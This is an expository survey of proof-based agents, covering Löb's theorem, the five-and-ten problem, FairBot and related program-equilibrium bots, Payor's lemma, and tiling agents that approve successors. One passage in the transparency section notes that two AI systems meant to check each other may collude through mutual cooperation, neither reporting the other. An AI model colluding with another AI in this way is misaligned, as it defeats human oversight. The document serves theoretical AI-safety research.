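A search for proofs is a predictor that abstains when it finds nothing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called AntiBot, which searches all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that AntiBot defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound theory has no such proof of at most k symbols, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making the theorem false. So AntiBot finds nothing and defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore provable,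 but, like Parikh's sentence, only by a proof of more than k symbols.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that acts on proofs about itself can also go wrong without trying to contradict anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties that agents face when they are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The world is as simple as possible, and U is always equal to A. The agent's code is:

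1. Search for a proof, for some x and y among 0, 5 and 10 with x > y, of the sentence "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
2. If you find one, take $5.
3. Otherwise, take $10.

This looks safe. A proof that $5 leads to more money than $10 seems to be a good reason to take $5, and one would expect no such proof to exist. But consider the sentence P:

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

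Let T be the theory in which the agent searches for proofs, and assume for now that the search is long enough to find any proof that exists. T knows the code of the agent and the world, so we can reason in T as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the search succeeds, with P or another sentence of the same form, and the agent takes $5. So A = 5.
3. Since U = A, we get U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
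4. Since A = 5, the condition A = 10 is false, and the second half of P is true as well.
5. So P is true.

This shows that ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P, or of a similar sentence, and takes $5.

T has proved only true statements. It also proves that if A = 10 then U = 10, because U = A. Both conditionals about $10 are vacuously true because the agent doesn't take it. The mistake is in the decision rule, which treats "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what would happen if the agent chose differently. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of P a *spurious proof*. A longer search doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find such a proof.

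An agent that uses probabilities has a related difficulty. If it is certain that it will take $5, it assigns probability 0 to A = 10, and calculating the expected value of U given A = 10 requires dividing by 0.

The code above treats the two bills differently, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. We could instead let the agent accept any proof about what both actions lead to and take the action with the better outcome. Its choice then depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, because the proof from U = A is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and their length hardly depends on how complicated the world is. *Embedded Agency* points out that if we replace the world with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the spurious proof becomes the shortest.

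Another proposal is to make the agent uncertain about the problem it faces or about its own hardware. An agent that is only 95% sure that it faces this problem can still reason the same way about the case where it does. Uncertainty about its hardware makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but not sensible. Suppose the agent is sure that it turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects turning right to come with the other effects of the damage, and may turn left for that reason alone.

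An agent that uses *epsilon-exploration* occasionally takes each action at random, so that over many similar decisions it learns what its actions lead to. This doesn't work for decisions the agent faces only once, and it sometimes makes the agent take an action it has reason to think harmful.

The opposite-doing agent suggests a repair within logic. Suppose the agent first searches all proofs of at most k symbols and takes $10 if one of them proves A ≠ 10. If T is sound, this search never finds such a proof, because the agent would then take $10 and make the theorem false. So A ≠ 10 has no proof of k symbols or fewer. But P implies A ≠ 10, because U = A and U cannot be both 10 and 0. Every other sentence that could make the agent take $5 also implies A ≠ 10. So if the agent's second search has a slightly smaller limit than k, it finds no spurious proof and the agent takes $10. The drawback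 is that the agent must take an action if it finds a proof that it won't. One false axiom or a fault in the proof checker could then make it take any action on the list, however bad.

### FairBot

In the five-and-ten problem, a belief that makes itself true costs the agent $5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same mechanism can help both players. Each player cooperates or defects, and one player's payoffs might be:

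| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other does, defecting pays one more. Yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Now let each player submit a program, and let each program read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a term of Moshe Tennenholtz's from 2004, if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example goes back to papers by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s. It cooperates exactly when the other program's code is identical to its own. If t means "cooperate" and "eq" tests whether two numerals are equal, this is just a solution of

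X = eq⌜X⌝,

since X⌜Y⌝ = eq⌜X⌝⌜Y⌝. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate, and a player who replaces one copy with anything else gets at most 0. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it by one irrelevant symbol. Programs in actual tournaments have used looser tests. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan recalls one where many entries looked for a string of text that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little time to analyse its opponent.

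To avoid depending on the text, a program could run its opponent and see what it does. Two such programs would run each other forever. FairBot looks for a proof instead:

*Cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise, defect.*

If x is the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", then the code gives ⊢ □x → x, because when FairBot plays itself, it searches for a proof of x and cooperates if it finds one. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ x, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

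They also give a proof that doesn't depend on the two programs being the same. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Then:

1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, from the two codes.
2. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A ∧ B, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that search for proofs in different theories. For example, one can use PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. It is enough that each theory proves everything PA proves.

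If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent does. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, so it defects too and both get 0. PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates", so a proof of that sentence would make PA inconsistent. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot exactly when PA is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove that FairBot defects.

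FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues design PrudentBot to exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a stronger theory, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, which is needed to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, by the circular argument above. It defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

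### Limited time

FairBot as defined is not a program that anyone could run, because it has to consider infinitely many proofs before it defects. Andrew Critch complained in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that such agents "are not actually algorithms". The obvious remedy is to search only proofs of at most k symbols. Write □ₖx for "x has a proof of at most k symbols". For the limited FairBot we get

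⊢ □ₖx → x,

but Löb's theorem requires ⊢ □x → x, and a proof with more than k symbols would not make this FairBot cooperate. So the theorem doesn't apply, and one might suspect that only an agent with infinite time would cooperate.

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, showed that the suspicion is wrong. Let φ(k) be a formula about a number k. If T proves, for all k above some bound, that

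□ₖφ(k) → φ(k),

then for all sufficiently large k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. With "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" for φ(k), it follows that they do cooperate when k is large enough.

The proof follows Löb's but keeps track of lengths. Let g(k) be a limit much smaller than k, such as (log₂ k)². The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which T proves

ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → φ(k)).

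1. Reason in T, and suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
2. Then the statement that ψ(k) has such a proof also has a proof, which is longer but not by too much. This is D3 with lengths added.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of φ(k). If k is large, it has fewer than k symbols. So □ₖφ(k), and by the assumption, φ(k).
4. T has now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once. Putting in a particular k adds only about log₂ k symbols, so ψ(k) has a proof within the limit g(k).
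5. What step 1 only supposed is therefore true, and steps 2 and 3 now produce an actual proof of φ(k) with fewer than k symbols.

Critch assumes that the proof system can express every computable function, can write the number k with about log k symbols, and allows abbreviations. The fourth assumption, which concerns step 2, is that the system can verify any proof of ℓ symbols with a number of symbols proportional to ℓ.

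Duclaux and colleagues replace this last assumption with a theorem. They fix one proof system, PA with two extra constants for the two actions, and show that the number of symbols needed is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This bound is weaker than Critch's but sufficient, because step 2 applies it to g(k), not k. They don't need abbreviations, and the other two assumptions hold for their system. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole argument. The Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, including 96,000 for this bound, and language models wrote most of it.

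The theorem does not give a specific k. With g(k) = (log₂ k)² and a cost of exactly ℓ¹⁶ in step 2, step 3 would require (log₂ k)³² to be less than k, which holds for all k above 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Much smaller limits may work, since this calculation only shows where the proof is certain to succeed. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit limit for some standard system as an open problem and suggests starting with a computer search for two small agents in a weak system. For now, the results describe what the programs would do, since nobody runs the searches, which Duclaux and colleagues describe as finite but impractical.

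### Programs that look kinder

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). The opposite program is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". For large k, two CUPODs defect against each other, although CUPOD looks kinder and many readers expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem there is such a proof. With either program, the theorem implies that two copies take whichever action the program takes upon finding a proof.

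The 2022 paper conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they play each other. The symmetry argument for this has a gap, because exchanging the letters C and D in one program doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues chose their system to close this gap. One axiom makes one of the two action constants 0 and the other 1, without fixing which, so exchanging the constants turns every proof into another proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image therefore always take opposite actions against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must be the one that defects. This proves the conjecture in their system for every k.

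They also correct an example from the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you will defect". The paper stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p be "the program defects" and q "the opponent defects", so that

p ↔ □ₖ(¬p → q).

Let p be "the program defects" and q be "its opponent defects", and suppose the program defects if it finds a short enough proof of ¬p → q. If p has a proof of at most k symbols, then ¬p → q has a proof that is only slightly longer, and the full argument accounts for the extra length. The program therefore defects, so □ₖp → p. For large k, the bounded version of Löb's theorem then gives p, so the program defects against every opponent. This is another form of the five-and-ten problem. The statement "if I cooperate, you will defect" is true because the program doesn't cooperate.

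### The cost of proving that a search failed

Self-fulfilling proofs of cooperation take little computation to find, but some programs must also prove that another program's proof search will fail. To cooperate with FairBot, for example, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which FairBot does only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues use the stronger theory PA+1 for this check. When proof length is limited, a longer search replaces the stronger theory, but it isn't clear how much longer it must be.

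The difficulty is how long a theory's proof of its own consistency must be when only proofs up to a given length are considered. For each n, T can prove that none of its own proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, by checking them all. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any such proof in T needs at least nᵉ symbols, for some fixed e greater than 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

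Two PrudentBots that use the same limit k for both of their checks cooperate if the proof that a search fails fits within k, and defect otherwise. The same condition decides how such a PrudentBot plays against DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other 9 depend on questions like this. So FairBots still cooperate in the same way when time is limited, but cooperation between PrudentBots requires either a larger limit for one of the checks or an answer to an open problem.

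### Reading code without proofs

An agent can avoid the endless loop of simulations without using proofs. Levine describes programs that run the opponent's code but, with a small probability, act without running anything. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 1/100, and otherwise runs its opponent against itself and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each run has a 1/100 chance of being the last, so the chain ends after a hundred runs on average. The last program cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates only one time in a hundred. It lacks FairBot's complete protection, but its calculation can be carried out in practice. Levine reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have characterised the equilibria that such programs can reach.

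Other recent work uses language models to read other agents' code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) represent each agent's strategy as source code, because most learning agents are neural networks, whose millions of parameters another agent cannot interpret. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using its scores and the results of automatic tests. The players take turns doing this. According to Lin and colleagues, the method solves several small coordination games and a grid-world task in which agents gather food together. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented an evaluation of language models in such games at NeurIPS 2025, with first using language models this way. A model's reading of a program is a good guess, not a proof, so a program that relies on it can be exploited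 when the guess is wrong.

Duclaux and colleagues ask what happens when programs know only part of one another's code. They study eight simple programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in simulated populations where programs that score well become more common. When the programs read one another's complete code, every population tested ended in full cooperation.

They then gave each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, and let it cooperate if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least 0.8. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that was removed. In one version of the experiment, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, while at 0.48 every population reached full cooperation. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs,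 and the main results assume that the undecided searches fail. Cooperation is undesirable in the setting that Duclaux and colleagues care about, because if two AI systems are supposed to check each other, mutual cooperation may mean that neither reports the other.

### Payor's lemma

FairBot's cooperation depends on Löb's theorem, whose proof needs a specially constructed sentence ψ. A lemma by James Payor leads to similar cooperation without one. It states that

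if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof is short:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), by logic alone.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from 4 by D1.
6. ⊢ x, from 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could finish by citing the theorem, but the stronger assumption in line 3 makes this unnecessary.

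If □x means "x is true", D1 and D2 still hold. But □x → x also holds for every x, so Löb's theorem would prove every statement. Payor's assumption, however, becomes (x → x) → x, which is equivalent to x, so the lemma only derives x from x.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups. Let E be "every member of the group cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if the group's cooperation is provable, every member will cooperate. Then □(□E → E) implies E, so ⊢ E by the lemma, and every member cooperates. By the post's estimate, this is about three times as efficient as the route through Löb's theorem, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs.

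The lemma removes the additional sentence ψ, but some self-reference remains. E mentions the code of every member, so each program still needs access to its own code, which the second fixed point theorem provides.

These programs search for a different proof than FairBot does, and the lemma doesn't cover FairBot. For two FairBots we know that x is equivalent to □x, but we would need Löb's theorem to get Payor's assumption from this. Löb's theorem, or at least Gödel's second theorem, is also needed to show that the new programs are safe. Suppose one member of the group is DefectBot. Then T refutes E, so □E → E is equivalent to the consistency of T. T doesn't prove its own consistency, so the other members defect. If it did, they would cooperate and DefectBot would exploit them.

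Payor's lemma may also help agents that act on probabilities. Let □x mean that the agent gives x a probability of at least 90%. D2 then fails, because if A → B and A each have a probability of 90%, B may have only 80%. This breaks Löb's proof because it combines two boxed statements, which Payor's proof never does. Line 2 of Payor's proof needs only the rule that if ⊢ A → B, then ⊢ □A → □B. This rule holds if the agent never gives a consequence of A a lower probability than A.

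*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proposes a probabilistic version and includes a request for readers to check the mathematics. *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalisation as a possibility. The rule for line 2 is a strong requirement, because an agent with limited time won't notice every consequence of what it believes.

Acting on such beliefs carries the same danger as in the example of the two bills. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* warns that an agent which brings about whatever it considers probable will also bring about terrible outcomes if it considers them probable. FairBot avoids this only because its code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The same theorem makes two CUPODs defect, since each defects when it finds a proof that the other does.

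## Agents that approve their successors

An agent that acts on proofs may have to decide whether to build another agent or install a new version of its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in 2013. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of agents that are much like it, share its goal, and approve similar agents in turn, like a tile repeated across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for more people to work on the subject, treats tiling as a test of agent designs. A design is flawed if an agent built that way would choose to change to a different design. Most existing decision theories fail this test.

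### The obstacle

Let T be a theory that describes the world and extends PA. For an action b, let good(b) be the statement "if someone carries out b, then the goal is achieved or nothing important changes". The agent does b only if it has found a proof of good(b) in T.

One of its possible actions, c, is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T and then acts once. To do c, the agent needs a proof of good(c). The obvious one goes like this:

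1. ⊢ if the successor does b, then □good(b), for every b. This follows from the successor's code.
2. ⊢ if the successor does nothing, then nothing important changes. This is an assumption about the world.
3. ⊢ □good(b) → good(b), for every b.
4. ⊢ if the successor does b, then good(b), for every b. This follows from 1 and 3.
5. ⊢ good(c), from 2 and 4.

Line 3 expresses trust in T's proofs. By Löb's theorem, T proves □good(b) → good(b) only if it proves good(b), so T can prove line 3 only if it proves that every action is good, including any that makes the goal impossible. If T is sound and some action is bad, T does not prove line 3, and the agent cannot approve the successor by this argument. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. We can still see from outside T that if T is sound, every action the successor takes is good.

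The agent does not need line 3 if it can predict what the successor will do. For example, it is enough for T to prove both that the successor will do action 5 and that good(5) holds. But then the agent has already done the successor's thinking, and there was little point in building a successor that might be cleverer. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing its particular actions. They call this requirement the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In the proof above, the successor's actions appear only in statements about every b. Such reasoning is called *Vingean reflection*, also the title of a paper that Nate Soares presented in January 2015, according to LessWrong's *tiling agents*.

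The obstacle arises even when an agent does not have a single goal that is either achieved or not. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* studies an agent with a default action for every observation and an untrusted component, the *suggester*. The suggester may propose a different action, with a proof in T that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default.

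When the proposed action is to install a new agent of the same kind, the suggester must show that the new agent will do at least as well as its own defaults. The new agent either takes the default or has a proof in T that another action is at least as good, so the argument again depends on inferring that a statement is true because T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove that every action is at least as good as the default for every observation, which would make the default policy the worst possible.

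### The procrastination paradox

We could add line 3 to T as an axiom. This changes what counts as a proof, so the axiom has to be about proofs in the new theory, and the diagonal lemma lets us write an axiom that refers to the theory containing it. By Löb's theorem, the new theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so we learn little from this alone about what is wrong with an agent that trusts its successors.

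Fallenstein and Soares explain the problem with an agent whose goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It waits if it can prove that the button will still be pressed later, and presses the button otherwise. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I wait now.
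2. At the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
3. If I wait again, I will have found a proof that the button will be pressed after that.
4. What I prove is so, and therefore the button will be pressed.
5. In both cases the button will be pressed later, so I can wait now.

The agent waits. At the next step it repeats the argument and waits again, and nobody ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*, which Yudkowsky described in 2013.

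Step 4 repeats line 3. An agent using a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot take step 4, so this argument gives it no reason to wait and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox. However, the five steps use few details about proofs. They require only that the agent trust its later self enough, so Fallenstein and Soares expect similar trouble for agents that do not use formal logic.

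Lowering the standard for actions does not help either. Suppose we call an action *acceptable* if it is good or if T proves that it is acceptable:

⊢ acceptable(b) ↔ (good(b) ∨ □acceptable(b)).

The agent now does whatever it can prove acceptable, but T proves that every action is acceptable, whether or not it is good. This follows by Löb's theorem, because the equivalence gives ⊢ □acceptable(b) → acceptable(b). The rule therefore fails, although it appears to let the agent rely on a successor's proofs without claiming that they are true. The statement acceptable(b) is much like Henkin's sentence, which states its own provability.

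### Weaker successors

Agents can use the sequence of theories described earlier, each of which proves that the ones before it are reliable. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the axioms

"for every k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k)",

one for each formula φ(x). From here on, one theory *trusts* another if it proves all sentences of this form about it. An agent that starts with T₂ gets three generations:

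| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Why its parent can approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | We built it ourselves. |
| 2 | T₁ | T₂ trusts T₁. |
| 3 | T₀ | T₁ trusts T₀. |
| 4 | none | T₀ trusts no theory in the sequence. |

For generation 2, line 3 becomes "if T₁ proves good(b), then good(b)", which is a theorem of T₂. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the proofs are in T₁, not T₂. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting with T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times this way.

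The successors also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. For each height h, PA proves that the player beats every hydra of height h, but it does not prove this for all heights at once. T₁ proves the general statement, because it proves that PA has a proof for each h and it assumes that what PA proves is true. An agent using T₁ could therefore act on this theorem, while its successor could not.

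Agents still run out of theories if the first one uses a theory that trusts infinitely many others. Let T_ω contain the axioms of every Tₙ. T_ω trusts each Tₙ, so an agent that uses T_ω can build a successor that uses Tₙ for any n, but once the agent has chosen n, at most n further generations can follow. The sequence of theories can be extended using larger infinite ordinals, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agents will always run out.

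### Theories that trust the next one

What if the numbers go up instead, so that every Tₙ extends PA and trusts Tₙ₊₁? No theory would trust itself, and the sequence of successors could go on forever. The diagonal lemma again makes the circular definition possible, but the simplest version is inconsistent. Let θ be the statement "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves θ.
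2. Every Tₙ extends PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, meaning that Tₙ₊₁ proves ⊥.
3. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ proves ⊥.
4. This holds for every n, so θ is true.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves θ, then θ", and by Löb's theorem it proves θ. Since PA is sound, every Tₙ is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by attaching a condition to the axioms. Let ψ(n) mean "n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The axioms of Tₙ now state that if ψ(n) holds, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) holds for each n and can be verified by calculation, so each Tₙ still trusts Tₙ₊₁. But PA does not prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that statement is equivalent to the consistency of ZF. Step 3 of the argument requires this statement, so the argument fails.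 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also prove that the theories are consistent.

A strange drawback of this construction is that every agent in the sequence believes that ZF is inconsistent. Let χ be the statement "ZF is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves that every Tₙ proves χ. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves χ. If ψ(n) is true, χ follows from the axioms of Tₙ. If ψ(n) is false, then n is the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and χ follows directly. So Tₙ proves χ in either case. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves without the supposition that every Tₙ proves χ.

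These agents also procrastinate. The agent at step n uses Tₙ and waits if Tₙ proves that the button will be pressed later. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, the five steps of the paradox can be carried out in Tₙ. Every agent therefore waits, and every Tₙ proves, falsely, that someone will press the button. The theories here are consistent, so the paradox can't be dismissed as an effect of inconsistency.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of *sound* theories, each of which trusts the next for a limited class of statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe these as statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where ψ is now any property that a calculation can check. "At no time ℓ does the AI destroy the world" has this form if the environment is computable. "The button will be pressed at some time" does not, so the proof of the procrastination paradox does not apply. Each theory does trust the next,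 but PA cannot prove this for all n at once, by the argument about θ, which needs trust only for ⊥.

An agent can still use expected utility under this restriction if later rewards count for less and less. It can then compare the sum of the rewards up to a given time with an upper bound on the sum of all later rewards. Fallenstein and Soares show that such comparisons have the required form when the rewards, the discount factors and the sum of the discount factors are all computable rational numbers.

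### One theory with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a way for every generation to use the same theory, which they call *parametric polymorphism*. Add to PA a constant κ, which stands for some natural number, and for every formula φ(κ) the axiom

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

The box refers to proofs in the new theory, including those that use the new axioms. The theory is consistent because its axioms are true whatever number κ is, which we can show by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is false. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Everything the theory proves is then true as well, so if it proves φ(κ), φ(n) is true. The new axioms require exactly this when κ is n+1, so they are true in that case too.

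The theory does not prove κ > 0, because κ might be 0. It therefore proves □φ → φ only on the condition that κ > 0, so Löb's theorem does not yield a proof of φ.

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing terrible will happen for κ steps. If a successor has such a proof and κ > 0, its parent can conclude that nothing terrible will happen for κ−1 steps after the successor is built. Building the successor takes one step, which brings the total to κ. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the successor, and every later generation can approve its own successor in the same way.

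If an agent may wait only when it can prove that the button will be pressed within κ steps, it presses the button instead of waiting. No such proof exists, because it would have to cover the case κ = 0, which leaves no time for waiting. However, it isn't clear what κ means to an agent that uses this method, or what it would be like for a rational agent to believe this theory.

All of these constructions also assume that the agent can prove enough about its environment, including line 2 of the original argument. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) shows that environments described by causal graphs with a certain structure meet the requirements of one earlier result for proof-based agents.

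### Probabilities in place of proofs

Paul Christiano suggested replacing the theory's trust in its proofs with accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. By Tarski's theorem, a theory cannot contain a formula that defines its own truth. Christiano's theory instead assigns a probability P(φ) to each sentence φ, and its language has a symbol P for this assignment. The *reflection principle* in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states that, for all rational numbers a and b,

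if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

So if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the theory is certain that it does.

The diagonal lemma still supplies a liar sentence, G, equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the theory would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to G, which contradicts P(G) being below 0.3. If P(G) were above 0.3, the theory would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. So P(G) must be exactly 0.3. This value causes no contradiction, because the principle requires probability 1 only for statements that place P(G) in an open interval. The theory assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower open interval around 0.3, but it assigns probability only 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3, so it never settles the exact value.

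Finding a single assignment that satisfies the principle for all sentences requires a different fixed point theorem. For each coherent assignment P, consider the set of all coherent assignments that assign probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b. P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when it belongs to this set. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P does. The theorem applies when the points, here the coherent assignments, form a compact convex space and each point's set is convex, non-empty, and varies with the point in a suitably continuous way.

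In combinatory logic we could write down a fixed point, W⌜W⌝, and run it, but Kakutani's theorem shows only that a suitable P exists. According to the post that announced the result, nobody had computed such a P or shown how a self-modifying agent would use one. A commenter also found assignments that satisfy the principle but lead an agent into the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein later showed that Christiano's system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

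*Logical induction*, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is computable in principle. Each day, an algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for sentences of mathematics, as if a share in a sentence paid 1 if the sentence were true. The prices serve as probabilities, and they must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To ensure this, the algorithm combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which Kakutani's generalises, and the algorithm finds a good enough approximation by search.

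A logical inductor has a form of *self-trust*. Conditional on its price for φ on some future day being above p, its price for φ today is at least approximately p. The error disappears only as the days go on, with no useful bound for any particular day. The sharp condition "above p" also has to be replaced by one that phases in gradually, because a sharp condition would allow liar sentences like G again. This result is about beliefs and does not by itself provide an agent that chooses actions or approves successors.

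In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the question for agents that maximise expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which means they evaluate actions using the beliefs they held before making any observations. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, with an action for every possible observation.

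The proof of the tiling theorem for this version takes only a few lines. Suppose one policy has the agent modify itself so that it does a′ on observing o′, and another has it only appear to modify itself but still do a′ on observing o′. If the world responds only to what the agent does and not to how it decides, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice and never has to trust a separate decision by a later self.

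In the other version, the agent chooses an action for each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice. It is told which choice it is making, but the second time it doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too. An agent like this might want to modify itself to coordinate better. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each individual action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. The agent then has no strict preference for self-modification, but they concede that the result depends mostly on this assumption. They then look for weaker assumptions, and they present all their results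 as sketches.

Probabilities remove the particular derivation that leads to the Löbian obstacle, but they don't by themselves justify an agent's trust in its successors. In Christiano's system, they don't prevent procrastination either.

### Does the obstacle matter?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, acknowledges that the paper's agents are far from any realistic AI. It defends the use of proof by arguing that small risks accumulate over many changes. If a system tests each change to itself, but each still has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being disastrous, the chance of making a thousand changes without disaster is about 37%. The theorems of a theory with true axioms are all true, so a system that relied on proof would not take a fresh risk with each change. The post applies this argument only to certain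 changes, such as those affecting how a system represents its goals, and only in the predictable environment of a computer chip.

It also compares the model to a program that plays perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a program would be useless in practice, but someone who could not describe it even in theory would not understand chess well enough to write a practical one.

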